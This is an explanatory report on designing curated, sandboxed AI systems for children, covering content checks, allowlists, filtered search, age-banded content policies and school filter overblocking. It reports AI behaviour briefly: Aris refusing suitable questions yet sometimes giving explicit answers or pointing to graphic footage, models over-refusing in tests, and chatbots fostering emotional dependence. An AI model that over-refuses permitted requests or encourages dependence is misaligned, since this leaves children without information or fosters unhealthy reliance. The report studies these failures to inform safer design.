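# Sandboxed and Curated AI for Children: Filtering What an AI Reads, and the Limits of Moderation Classifiers

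## What a curated AI for children is and what has been proposed

A curated AI for children answers questions from material that is on an approved list or that a person or an automatic checker has approved. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, warns parents in *How to Help Kids Stay Safe with Google's AI Search* that ordinary AI search draws on the entire internet, including unreliable sources. Designers of curated systems want to limit the sources before the AI reads any of them.

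The idea predates chatbots, and children's web portals and school filters are older still. In *A.I. Nanny*, an undergraduate dissertation at the University of Malta, Cassar (2013) described a prototype "buffer" between the web and children aged 5 to 11. It supplied material that parents had chosen, rather than removing what they disliked as an ordinary filter does. Cassar tried it with 125 children, mainly to find out which games and exercises kept them interested while they learned.

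### One question, six checks

Suppose a ten-year-old doing history homework asks an AI agent, "Why did people burn witches?" An agent is an AI model that takes steps on its own, such as searching the web and opening pages, before it answers. A designer can place a check at six points in this process.

The earliest point for a check is the question itself. A moderation classifier, a program that labels or scores text or images as acceptable or unsuitable, can examine the question before the agent does anything. This question is about burning people alive, so a crude classifier may block it and leave the child without an answer. MIT App Inventor, a tool for beginners to build phone apps, checks prompts at this point. In the forum thread *Chatbot (Component , not extension) Extension*, a developer explains that the tool sends each prompt to OpenAI's moderation service and forwards it to the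 language model only if it passes. The model's provider may still refuse it, so a child can run into two sets of rules.

Next, the agent turns the question into a search. The designer can have the query reworded or turn on the search engine's own filter, such as Google's SafeSearch. The results might come from an encyclopedia, a museum, a horror film fan site and a forum about executions.

A site check uses only the address. An allowlist contains the only sites or pages the agent may open, while a blocklist contains those it may not. If the allowlist contains only encyclopedias and museums, the agent can't open the fan site or the forum, whatever they contain. This method takes little computation and is predictable, but it lets through a gruesome article on an approved site.

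A check on the page is meant to catch that article. Retrieval means fetching documents and giving their text to the model to use in its answer. The page check runs after the fetching and before the model gets the text, so it is the last check that can keep the text away from the model.

The model then writes its answer, and an output check examines the answer before the child sees it. The page check can't replace this step, because a model can produce something unsuitable from suitable pages. Later, a parent, a teacher or the operator reviews the logs. This is too late to change the answer to the witch question, but they can correct the list or the rules before the next question.

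The same program can check the child's question, the page the AI reads and the AI's answer. Developers call this program a guard model when they build it from a large language model.

### Reading, acting and speaking

Descriptions of "safe AI for kids" often fail to distinguish between limits on what the agent reads, what it can do, and what it says. Site and page checks limit what it reads. A sandbox mainly limits what it can do, through technical restrictions on access and actions, such as no accounts, purchases, forms or messages. Written instructions and output checks limit what it says. A system can have strict limits in one of these areas and weak limits in the others.

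*If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes ToyTalk, a system for configuring talking toys. Its agent is tightly sandboxed: it can only search uploaded documents, use a restricted calculator and, optionally, search the web. Whether ToyTalk is also a curated environment, in which the AI can read only approved material, depends on whether web search is turned on. With web search on, the toy still cannot buy anything or write to anyone, but it may read whatever the search returns unless something else filters the results.

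At the other extreme, *AI for my 10-year-old son* describes a parent's private chat program whose written instructions rule out sexual content, profanity and other unsuitable material. The instructions limit only what the program says. *Safety guidance*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, defends relying on the model in this way, with the content filter as a last failsafe. The goal is a system that can "engage with any material" and turn it into something that fits the values its maker gave it. Experiments were under way when the post was written, but there were no results yet.

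The disagreement is over whether a model that has just read something gruesome can be trusted to leave it out of an answer to a child. If it reliably can, curating what it reads adds little protection. Advocates of curation would rather not rely on the model for this. They can avoid doing so for retrieved text, but not for what the model learned in training.

### How many children use AI, and for what

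Most children in the countries with recent surveys have already used AI, mostly without a curated version. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published by the UK communications regulator Ofcom on 24 November, compares that share with two thirds of adults. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. Of the children who go online, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among those users, 53% did so for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* adds that 35% of child users use chatbots daily, but it gives the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17, so the figure is less certain for the youngest. An earlier report by Ofcom (2026), from May, put AI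 use among 8- to 17-year-olds at 56%. The two surveys may have asked different questions, so the gap is not reliable evidence of growth over six months.

In the United States, the popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. In a survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, 36% of 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds had used one anyway (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026).

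Australian figures suggest that children use AI for more than homework. According to *From homework to heartache*, by the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, 78% of children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI assistant, and 54% of those who had used assistants or companions did so for personal or social reasons. That is six times Ofcom's 9%, probably because eSafety also counted advice about the child's life, questions about health and talk about feelings. The broader count seems more useful to a designer, because a reading list of museums and encyclopedias suits the witch question but has much less to offer a child who wants to know why a friend has stopped speaking to them.

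### Agents that read only cleared text

The most literal form of the proposal is an agent that searches the open web but reads only text that an automatic checker has passed. AetherForge's *AetherChat* advertises something close to this. According to the company, several classifiers check the child's message, and a router picks a model. A web search then runs under strict SafeSearch, and an AI screens each result. The model writes for one of three age bands (5–9, 10–12 or 13–17), and a last check blocks or rewrites the answer. Parents see summaries and alerts. AetherForge does not specify whether the screening covers a whole page or only the short extract shown in search results, and a harmless extract can come from a page with much worse material further down. The company publishes sample exchanges based on test conversations, but no count of what the checks missed or wrongly blocked.

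Hobby projects can do much less than this. *Kids friendly and safe Streamlit Chatbot* combines GPT-4.1 with web search, has separate versions for three groups of school grades, and uses OpenAI's moderation service to filter unsafe prompts. The post mentions no check on the pages the search returns, and a prompt filter can't catch a bad page that comes up for an innocent question.

*Safeguarding AI Agents* (Domkundwar, NS and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment that bears on where the checks should go, although it did not involve children. It compared three ways of guarding a customer-support agent that could search the web: a language-model filter on the input and output, a "safety agent" that edited the draft answer, and a manager program that consulted the safety agent between every step. The researchers scored responses to 21 malicious prompts from 0 (highly dangerous) to 3 (safe).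 On the text prompts, with GPT-4o as the model, the unguarded agent averaged 1.87, the filter 2.94, the safety agent 2.81 and the manager program 3.0.

Adding any check changes the score substantially, but the guarded versions differ little from one another. The published averages are all consistent with a set of 16 text prompts, in which case the difference between 2.94 and 3.0 is one point on one answer. All the problematic content in this test came from the user, so the scores don't measure how well a checker would catch unsuitable web pages.

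### Answer engines for children

Angel AI and Aris replace browsing with answers. New Atlas' *Parental controls 2.0* described an early version of Angel AI, an iPad app for children aged roughly 5 to 12, when about 100 families were testing it. The founder, Josh Thurman, listed what the company calls three layers of safety. The app assesses whether a question suits the child's age, checks it against a list of topics that are probably unsuitable, and has an AI assess the language model's answer. The app then sends a screened query to outside services for images and videos. Thurman doesn't mention any check on what those services return, though the videos come from YouTube's children's service.

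Parents can see the questions and receive alerts. In Hypepotamus' *Angel AI Has A Plan To Build A Better, Safer Browser*, another founder, Tim Estes, says that the AI "sits between content and the child" and that the app notifies parents about questions on puberty, politics or religion. These are the founders' claims, and neither article includes test results. One New Atlas reader objected that a child using Angel cannot open a suitable website or play a game that the parents consider safe, and would have preferred a real browser with an allowlist and an assistant on top.

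Aris strips out more. Its maker launched it on the forum Hacker News in September 2025, and *Show HN* (andrewdug, 2025) describes language models combined with "policy engines" and web search, which return an answer without links, images or advertisements. Parents set the banned topics and can, for example, protect a younger child's belief in Santa. The post does not explain whether the policy engines examine the retrieved pages or only the question and the answer.

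Forum users tried Aris straight away. One asked how babies are made and reported that it refused about two times in three and otherwise gave a very explicit explanation. Another found that it would not discuss anatomy but would point to graphic footage of a killing. When the same user wrote about a father who was bleeding and could not talk, Aris replied with a note about moderation settings. The maker could not reproduce the explicit explanation or the pointer to the footage, and doubted whether Aris should give emergency help. These anecdotes are not enough to estimate an error rate. But if the first report is right, Aris can refuse a question on one attempt and answer it explicitly on the next, so a demonstration without failures is weak evidence that the filter works.

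### Closed collections

A designer can also avoid the open web entirely. Curriculum Visions' *Why Toby is safe (and accurate)* describes a helper that works only inside the educational publisher's own site, holds no conversations and offers overviews that its authors and editors scripted. This is the maker's description too, but the claim is modest enough to be believable. Because people wrote both the site's material and the overviews, there is little AI to check.

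A more ambitious case comes from public health, though its users are members of the public seeking help with maternal and child health, not children. *A Safety-First Gateway Architecture for Trusted Public Health Resource Navigation* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a chatbot for South Carolina residents that retrieves only from 269 resource records and 51 medical terms. The Institute for Families in Society compiled the collection, and reviewers checked each item with advice from experts in the field. People therefore did the main check on what the chatbot reads before anyone asked it a question. When a question arrives, the system handles emergencies, turns away questions outside its scope, and gives a safe fallback reply if the collection has nothing relevant. Further checks keep diagnosis and dosage advice out of the answer, every answer must name its sources, and logs record the safety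 decisions.

Some of these safeguards are weaker than they sound. The emergency handling consists of instructions to the model and a predefined response, so it depends on the model following the instructions. *MATRI* (2026), another maternal-health assistant with a curated collection, puts a separate router in front of the model. In safety-critical cases, the router returns a template written by experts instead of having the model write a reply.

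Torkian and Zhou tested five scenarios, including a request for a resource, an off-topic question and an emergency, and marked all five "met". They acknowledge that this verifies the workflow but does not measure clinical safety, factual accuracy or retrieval quality. No program compares the statements in an answer with the records it cites. There is also no formal procedure yet for admitting, rechecking or withdrawing records, which any curated collection will need as its pages become outdated. The 269 records cover one subject in one state, a narrower range than a ten-year-old would ask about.

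### Frameworks on paper

*LLMs and Childhood Safety* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also proposes standards for any such product, with nine metrics grouped under content safety, behavioural ethics, and cultural and developmental sensitivity. It calls for filters that scale with age, dashboards for parents, and anonymisation of conversations within 24 hours unless a parent agrees to storage. Age filters would address a defect in Google's chatbot for younger children, which gave a 5-year-old and a 12-year-old the same responses when Common Sense Media assessed it in *Gemini Under 13*.

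The framework requires AI tools to be 95% accurate in avoiding harmful material, but Jiao and colleagues do not say what the 95% is a share of. If it is a share of all answers, a product with no filter could pass as long as children rarely asked anything risky. If it is a share of the harmful material, some existing systems fall far short. In a 2025 study, even the best system missed about a third of risky conversations between young people and AI.

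Who should approve the material is also unsettled. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) suggests involving parents and teachers in choosing it, and notes that designers often still decide in practice. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, reviewed 100 studies of young people and AI and found stronger filtering of source material among the suggested safeguards. For most of the risks they catalogued, researchers had only proposed remedies. Few remedies had been built into working systems, fewer had been evaluated, and the evaluations often measured technical performance instead of whether children came to less harm.

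The categories that the checkers use also have a gap. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) reviewed 17 published safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks and could classify 144 categories. Of these, 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent, and 15 the user's own condition or the effect on the user. None covers a child who mentions that another person is hurting them. Egal and Taskin also gave six consumer chatbots five invented disclosures of this kind, and none of the 30 replies included the open, non-leading follow-up question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. Angel AI and AetherChat both send sensitive topics to the parents, which is sensible for most families, but Egal and Taskin point out that this is not a neutral choice when a parent may be the source of the harm.

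## Deciding what is unsuitable, and for what age

"Unsuitable" has to be defined before anyone can choose a moderation classifier or measure how well it works. The definition belongs in a content policy, the written rules on what is unsuitable, for which ages, and what to do about it.

How well a classifier performs depends on the policy used to judge it. Suppose a classifier checks 100 pages and blocks 12. One family considers 20 of the 100 unsuitable, including all 12 that were blocked. For this family, the classifier's recall, the share of unsuitable pages it catches, is 60%, and its precision, the share of blocked pages that are unsuitable, is 100%. A second family objects to only six pages, all among the 12. For them, the same blocking decisions have 100% recall and 50% precision. Parents therefore learn very little from a vendor's claim of "99% accurate" filtering unless the vendor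 also publishes the policy behind it.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which have built-in definitions of "unsafe", with gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever policy the developer writes. A designer who picks a model of the first kind accepts its maker's definitions, and the maker may not have had children in mind. With the second kind, the designer has to write the policy. According to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and the results can include gaps in protection and overly broad filtering.

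### Writing the policy

OpenAI recommends that a policy have four parts: an instruction, definitions of the key terms, criteria that separate violations from acceptable material, and short examples from both sides of the boundary. It advises developers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. In early testing, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) worked best, and putting several policies in one prompt slightly reduced accuracy.

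That advice is for people who moderate websites. A children's policy also needs age bands and more actions than "allow" and "block". Four are enough for most cases:

- **Allow:** the model may use the page and answer normally.
- **Simplify:** the model may use the page but must leave out certain details.
- **Refer to an adult:** the model gives a short answer and directs the child to a suitable person or service.
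- **Block:** the system withholds the page or declines the question, and tells the child why.

The explanation matters because a refusal without one looks like a malfunction. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026), a set of standards for AI products in England's schools, calls for a notice in age-appropriate language whenever the product blocks something. A yes-or-no output isn't enough to select among four actions, so the policy also determines what kind of output the designer needs from the classifier.

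For the ten-year-old who asked why people burned witches, the entry on historical violence might contain these labelled examples:

- An encyclopedia article states that courts had convicted witches hanged or burned. *Allow.*
- A museum page describes instruments of torture one by one. *Simplify: mention torture, leave out the methods.*
- A horror fan site dwells on the victims' injuries for entertainment. *Block.*
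- The child adds that someone at home has threatened to hurt them. *Refer to an adult. This rule overrides the others.*

Age bands are harder to justify than examples. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,283 test prompts for child safety, uses the bands 0–6, 7–12 and 13–18. AetherChat's youngest band is 5–9, so a nine-year-old is grouped with five-year-olds in AetherChat and with twelve-year-olds in *SproutBench*. Xing and colleagues drew on developmental psychology for their bands but did not test where the lines should fall. It seems best to treat a band as a starting point that a parent or teacher can adjust, especially since the Department for Education also expects filtering to reflect special educational needs.

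### Three ways of dividing the harms

The broadest scheme in common use sorts online risks to children into four classes, which *The 4Cs* (Livingstone and Stoilova, 2021) defines by the child's role. *Content* risks come from material that the child finds or receives. *Contact* risks come from potentially harmful interactions that an adult starts, such as grooming. *Conduct* risks mostly come from other children, and the child may be a witness, a participant or a victim. *Contract* risks come from commercial or contractual arrangements, such as gambling, unfair terms and the use of personal data. England's statutory guidance for schools uses the same scheme but calls the fourth class "commerce" (Govender, 2026, *The 4 Cs of online safety*).

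Under this scheme, curating what an AI reads addresses only the content risks. A sandbox removes many of the opportunities for harmful contact and some of the contract risks, but not the risk that the company misuses the child's conversations. The scheme also predates the popular chatbots, and a chatbot that behaves like an intimate friend doesn't fit neatly into any class, because it is neither an adult who made contact nor another child.

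The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is much more specific about content. Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act* lists four kinds of "primary priority content" and eight kinds of "priority content". Primary priority content is pornography and material that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Social platforms must use systems designed to prevent children of any age from encountering it, while search services must minimise the risk, according to Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025). Priority content covers abuse, incitement to hatred, bullying, serious violence, dangerous stunts and harmful substances. For this content, companies must protect the age groups they judge to be at risk. A further category covers any other content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number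 of children. RPC's *Ofcom publishes children's online safety codes and risk assessment guidance* gives body-image and depressive content as examples.

These definitions would leave two gaps in a content policy for an agent that reads text. The Act's definition of pornographic content harmful to children excludes text-only material, so Ofcom lists written erotica as falling outside it. Ofcom cautions that material outside this definition may still be inappropriate for some ages. The child-protection duties also exempt material from recognised news publishers, even when it is gruesome.

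The third scheme is specific to AI. Rath, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety for Children*, list 12 categories:

- self-harm
- violence
- child exploitation
- vulgar language
- sexual content
- racist content
- LGBTQ under-representation
- radicalisation
- regulated goods and illegal activities
- education
- family
- health

Some of these categories rarely appear in lists for adults. "Education" covers material that adds to academic pressure, and "family" covers domestic abuse and neglect. The LGBTQ category includes content that stigmatises LGBTQ people and content that ignores them. Checking pages one at a time cannot detect this second harm, because it lies in what the whole collection leaves out.

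Rath and colleagues tested six language models with 560 simulated children, each with its own personality and interests. Another model played the child and tried to draw out harmful replies over five turns, and GPT-4o judged the results. In the sexual category, 75.4% of conversations with simulated children contained at least one harmful reply, against 16.7% with simulated adults. In the LGBTQ category, the figures were 12.1% and 6.7%. The models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products, but the gap between children and adults still shows that a model can do fairly well by adult standards and badly by a child's. The study treats everyone under 18 alike, so it supplies categories for a policy but no age bands.

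### Harms that are not on any page

A page check can look for a graphic injury, a pornographic image or instructions for a dangerous stunt, because these are on the page itself. It has to examine the whole page, including the comments. Ofcom notes that a harmless post about recovering from self-harm can attract comments that describe methods.

Other harms arise only in the conversation. OpenAI has published policies for six kinds of risk to teenagers, one of which is romantic or violent roleplay, and a model can write that without drawing on a web page. A child who asks for help composing insults about a classmate also creates a conduct risk without opening a web page.

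Whether a page is suitable can depend on the conversation. An article on counting calories suits nutrition homework, but it could harm a child who has just said they are skipping meals to get thin. A checker that receives only the article will rate it the same in both cases.

Emotional dependence is harder still, because it builds up over many replies that would each pass a check. The Department for Education lists phrases for school products to avoid, such as "You can trust me" and "No one else will understand", and expects filtering to work throughout a conversation. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that Australia's lower house amended a bill so that its definition of harmful material and conduct includes chatbots designed to simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence.

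In the simulated conversations in *LLM Safety for Children*, a check on only the opening exchange would have missed about three quarters of the failures. Among the conversations that went wrong, the first harmful reply came in the first turn in about 25% of cases, in the second turn in 3%, and in the third turn in 48%. The dip in the second turn suggests that the way the test model steered the conversations shaped the pattern, so the exact figures probably don't describe conversations with real children.

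A designer therefore needs rules for how the AI behaves as well as what it reads. The organisation everyone.ai, which advised OpenAI on the teen policies, has written a first behavioural policy on exclusivity and overreliance.

### One question at three ages

"How are babies made?" is a good test of a content policy because children of very different ages ask it, and a crude filter will treat it as a question about sex. One workable set of entries looks like this:

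| Age | Page the agent may use | Treatment | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A children's encyclopedia or picture-book page | Two or three sentences with the correct words: a sperm and an egg join, and a baby grows in the uterus | Simplify, and suggest a parent or another trusted adult for further questions |
| 10 | A school-level article on puberty and reproduction, with labelled diagrams | A plain account of intercourse, pregnancy and puberty, with a short mention of contraception and fertility treatment | Allow |
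| 15 | A health service's pages on conception, contraception and sexual health | Full factual detail, including how well contraceptive methods work, consent and where to get help | Allow, and refer to a clinic or trusted adult if the teenager may be pregnant or under pressure |

The topic is suitable at all three ages, but a pornographic video or an erotic story about it is unsuitable at all three because of how it treats the topic. The health service's pages contain nothing obscene, but they are too difficult for a six-year-old and cover questions the child did not ask. The remedy for those pages is to simplify them. A policy that can only block would treat a leaflet on contraception the same way as pornography.

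Ofcom treats content as pornographic if it is reasonable to assume that it was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. Nudity makes that more likely, and a clear educational or artistic purpose makes it less likely. Anatomical diagrams and children's sex education therefore fall outside the definition. A video of fully clothed people can meet it if they simulate sex, use pornographic language and show no other purpose. A filter that looks for bare skin or the word "sex" would block the diagrams and sex education but miss the video.

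The user who asked Aris this question reported both kinds of mistake: refusals of a suitable topic and an unsuitable treatment of it.

Families will disagree with parts of the table. Some parents would not want a ten-year-old to read about intercourse, and others would tell a six-year-old more. A policy can let parents move an entry up or down an age band. The adult in "refer to an adult" should not always be a parent. The Department for Education expects a school product to have the contact details of the school's safeguarding lead before anyone activates it. A product for the home needs an equivalent, such as a child helpline.

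### How much to exclude

A strong argument for strict exclusion is that wrongly blocking a page usually does less harm than wrongly allowing one. A child who meets a blocked page can usually ask an adult or find another source, but can't unsee something horrifying. Many children also come across such material without looking for it. Rath and colleagues cite earlier research in which about two thirds of children's exposure to sexual content was unwanted. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety* (2025) repeats Ofcom's figure that three in five teenagers had seen harmful content in a four-week period.

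The amount of harm this exposure does is less certain. Livingstone and Stoilova distinguish risk, the probability of harm, from harm itself. Seeing pornography puts a child at risk, but whether harm follows depends on the child, the family and the support available. The three-in-five figure measures exposure. Rath and colleagues also cite studies that link more exposure to online content with a higher risk of self-harm. That link doesn't by itself show that the content caused the self-harm, because distressed teenagers may be more likely to look for such content.

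The case for limiting filters starts from the child's right to information. Article 17 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child commits governments to ensuring that children have access to material from diverse sources, especially material that promotes their well-being and health. The same article encourages guidelines to protect children from injurious material, so it supports both filtering and limits on it. Ofcom similarly describes artistic and educational content as important for children's development.

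This argument is strongest for sexual health and LGBTQ material. Web filters have a record of blocking both, and the children who need the information may be the least able to ask at home. A teenager who can't ask a parent about contraception or being gay loses more from a blocked page than a child who wanted a game. If the curated AI refuses to answer, the child can still ask an ordinary chatbot with fewer restrictions.

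Some evidence suggests that caution makes models less useful. Rath and colleagues divided each model's refusal rate by its share of conversations without a harmful reply. The result was over 60% for two Llama 2 models, which were among the safer ones tested, and about 20% for GPT-4o. But the simulated children were trying to provoke harmful replies, so many of those refusals may have been correct. The study also did not measure what a real child would have lost.

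Defenders of guided exposure add that children learn to handle risk by meeting some of it. Livingstone and Stoilova report UNICEF's view that some risk can help children learn and become resilient, depending on their maturity and circumstances. They warn that overprotection can undermine the opportunities for which society gives children internet access. This is plausible, but their paper classifies risks and does not test whether guided exposure works. The argument also depends on a guide being present, since a child who reads about a massacre with a teacher is in a different position from one who reads about it alone at night.

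The two sides have their strongest arguments on different material, so a single strictness setting for everything is a poor way to settle the dispute. Blocking instructions for self-harm deprives a child of almost nothing, provided that pages offering help stay open, but blocking everything about sex, war or sexual orientation deprives them of a great deal, including much that is harmless. A designer can be strict on the first group and judge material in the second by how it treats its subject. The evidence does not establish the exact age at which to relax a rule, so people have to choose it.

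### Who decides

Governments set the minimum requirements, and in the UK these depend on how the AI works. The Online Safety Act already covers a chatbot that searches the live internet. It does not cover one that generates its own answers and does not let users share them, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Tamsin Blow of the law firm CMS says the Act applies when a chatbot searches more than one website or database. An agent that reads the open web is therefore covered, while a helper confined to one publisher's site probably is not. The government's consultation on closing the gap deals with illegal content, so it would not extend the rules on legal material that is unsuitable for children.

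The state makes some of these decisions for every family. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) sets out a ban on social media for under-16s from spring 2027, with an exemption for dedicated educational platforms. The UK government will also require chatbots to keep under-18s away from features designed for sexually explicit interaction. It says its measures put power back in parents' hands, although a ban also takes a decision away from parents who would have chosen differently. The government reports that nine in ten parents backed the ban in a consultation that drew more than 116,000 responses. People chose whether to respond, so the figure may overstate support among parents generally.

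Schools decide within those limits, and they have staff who can supervise. *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026), guidance for schools and filter makers, warns that no filter is 100% effective and that filtering also needs good teaching and supervision. Parents decide at home, but only through the settings a product offers. For example, OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* describes a safe search setting that hides explicit links and is on by default for teenagers. It also describes a health feature that is on by default but can be turned off by a parent with a linked account.

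In practice, the company makes most of the detailed choices. Its staff write or adopt the definitions, choose the age bands and decide which settings parents see. A parent who wants to know what a product will tell a ten-year-old about babies can ask the company for its content policy, including the labelled examples.

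## Choosing what the agent may read

A person or a program has to apply the content policy to web pages. Whether people or programs check most of the pages depends on how much of the web the agent may open.

The narrowest set of sources is a fixed library of texts that people have read in full. An allowlist of sites is wider because it lets in pages that no reviewer has opened. A filtered search index covers most of the web, except what a company's software removes. The widest option is the open web, with checks on individual pages.

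| Source set | Who approves | How fast it goes stale | Upkeep | Questions it can't answer | How unsuitable material gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | Editors or teachers, text by text | Within a day for news, over years for history | Expensive to build, cheap afterwards | Recent events, hobbies, anything the editors didn't foresee | An editor's misjudgement, or a teenager's text that reaches a six-year-old |
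| Allowlist | Staff, site by site | Pages stay current, but the list decays as sites close or change | Steady staff time | Those with answers only on forums, fan sites and small specialist sites | Unread pages, comments, advertisements |
| Filtered search index | Mostly a filtering company's software | The index renews itself, but labels lag behind new sites | A fee, plus staff time for unblocking | Subjects the filter confuses with sex, drugs or violence | New or mislabelled pages |
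| Open web with page checks | A classifier, page by page | Hardly at all | Computation for every page | Whatever the classifier wrongly blocks | Whatever the classifier misses |

The South Carolina health chatbot uses a fixed library, while AetherChat is near the other end.

Any of the four should be able to answer the witch question. The library can't answer "Who won last night?", and most allowlists can't answer "How do I beat the last level?" because the answer is on a fan forum they leave out. A filtered index should easily answer "How do I know if I'm gay?", but the record of school filters suggests otherwise.

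### Two allowlists for children

In 2002 the US Congress created .kids.us, a group of web addresses reserved for sites suitable for children aged 13 and younger. The law banned pornography, violence, gambling and other mature content, tightly restricted two-way messaging, and prohibited links to anything outside the zone. Neustar, which ran the .us addresses, hired another company to review and monitor the sites. *Testimony of Michael D. Gallagher*, an official account from 2004, reports that over 1,700 names were registered in the first eight months.

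Few of those names became websites. eWeek quotes a government document showing that active sites fell from 23 in 2004 to 20 in 2006, and registrations from 1,505 to 1,145. According to the usTLD Stakeholder Council's *Suspension of Kids.us Namespace* (2015), 651 registrations and six active sites remained by 2011. The six sites together had 470 unique visitors a year. The Department of Commerce let Neustar suspend the project in 2012. In a later tender, which Domain Incite quotes, the government asked bidders for "innovative approaches" to reviving it.

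The Council blames the restrictive rules, which only Congress could change. Those rules do seem to be what deterred publishers. A name cost registrars only $6 a year, but the publisher had to submit the site for review and remove every outside link. All six surviving sites belonged to organisations with a bigger presence elsewhere on the web.

The German search engine fragFINN, for children aged 6 to 12, has lasted much longer. Its association dates from 2007, and the engine still shows only sites that its media-education staff have checked, according to fragFINN (2026). It lists existing sites, so publishers don't have to build anything new. In 2020 it handled about 350,000 searches and received 250 site suggestions a month, and its list contained about 13,000 web addresses, according to fragFINN (2020). A brochure, fragFINN (2021), describes daily updates and regular rechecks.

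Even this list is short of suitable sites to include. fragFINN (2025) reported that it contained over 3,400 websites and that the number of sites made for children was steadily falling. The 13,000 addresses and the 3,400 websites are different units, so comparing them does not show how much the list has shrunk. An allowlist is limited by the sites that exist, and more staff would not solve that problem.

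The staff can add sites written for adults, but these are harder to judge. fragFINN (2016) notes that news sites and advice pages on addiction, illness and sexuality may frighten children under 12 or be impossible for them to understand. Unlike a search engine, an agent could simplify a page to make it easier to understand. The association lists child-safe AI as part of its work for 2026 (fragFINN, 2025).

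### Filtered search at three settings

The best measurement of filtered search is 24 years old. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a US health policy organisation, wanted to know whether filters that block pornography also block health information. *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, simulated a teenager's searches, 24 on health and six for pornography. It classified the sites that came up as health information (2,467), pornography (516) or other (1,004), then tested seven filters on them, each at two or three settings. Six of the filters were common in schools and libraries.

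| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health information blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

The middle column shows the filters' recall for pornography. The last column shows their false positive rate for health sites, which is the share of suitable sites they wrongly blocked. The strictest setting blocked about four more of every 100 pornographic sites than the loosest did, and about 23 more of every 100 health sites. It still missed one pornographic site in eleven. The choice of setting affected the blocking of health information more than the choice of product did.

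KFF's *See No Evil* (2002) concluded that filters could block pornography without significantly impeding access to health information, as long as they weren't on the most restrictive settings. That is fair for health information in general, but for some searches related to sex or homosexuality, such as "condoms" or "gay", even the loosest setting blocked about 10% of the health sites. The web and the filters have changed too much for these results to describe a current product, but a buyer can still ask a vendor for blocking rates by topic and filter setting.

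Using someone else's search index also means accepting the owner's terms. Many developers have built custom search on Google's Programmable Search Engine. Those who use it to search the entire web have until 1 January 2027 to switch to something else, according to Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*. heise's *Google is discontinuing its free web search index for developers* reports that new engines can cover at most 50 domains. A small developer setting up a new engine with the free tool can therefore search only a short allowlist, with room for about 1.5% of the sites on fragFINN's list.

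Rubin reports in *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI* that schools blocking Google's AI features will also lose its search engine from early 2027. One Michigan district had already published a browser extension that hides the AI summaries and keeps the ordinary results. According to its instructions, Google changes its search page often, so someone has to keep repairing the extension.

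### What school filters block

Nearly every US school filters the web, because a 2000 federal law requires schools to block obscene images if they receive subsidised internet access. Filtering companies sort websites into categories, and each district chooses which categories to block. The companies treat the full lists as proprietary, so a district often doesn't know what a category contains. Other filters block any page with certain words on it, whatever the context.

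Some of the labels are strange. EFF, a digital rights group, found that the filter Bess blocked computer science conference proceedings as "Electronic Commerce". The Markup obtained records from 16 school districts in 11 states for *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) and found more consequential cases. One Georgia district's filter had blocked videos about Picasso, a physics lesson and children's songs about the days of the week. In Rockwood, Missouri, the filter blocked middle school pupils from visiting the website of the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention for LGBTQ young people, but allowed the websites of organisations opposed to LGBTQ rights.

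An agent that relies on the same categories could make this worse. A pupil who sees a block page knows that something is missing, but an agent might use the remaining pages to answer a question about being gay and not mention that it couldn't open the others. A designer who buys a category list should therefore log what it blocks and have the agent tell the child when a blocked page limits the answer.

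The 16 districts' filters logged over 1.9 billion blocks in one month. That figure covers all blocks, not just mistaken ones, and includes advertisements and other parts of pages that a pupil would not notice. Thirteen districts also released the categories of the blocks, and pornography and nudity were not in any district's top ten. Pupils presumably try to open games far more often than pornography, so this doesn't prove that the filters were bad at blocking pornography.

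Surveys of people who use the filters give better evidence of overblocking. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) surveyed 1,316 high school students and 1,006 teachers for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Among those who said their school used a filter, 71% of students and 68% of teachers reported that it had blocked material students needed for an assignment. For 46% of students, the filter had interfered with an assignment at least three times in a year. These figures rely on memory, and students may exaggerate, but teachers have less reason to and gave nearly the same answer.

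Despite strict blocking, 62% of students in the same survey said they had used a workaround. *Schools are trying to block children from accessing dangerous content and games* (Mader, 2026) describes a seven-year-old who played Minecraft and watched YouTube on a school laptop during lessons.

Mistakes also last longer when nobody can report them. In ten of the 16 districts The Markup examined, students could not appeal a block, and in three more they had to go through a teacher. A "please check this page" button would be easy to add to a curated AI, and staff could use the requests to see where the list is too narrow.

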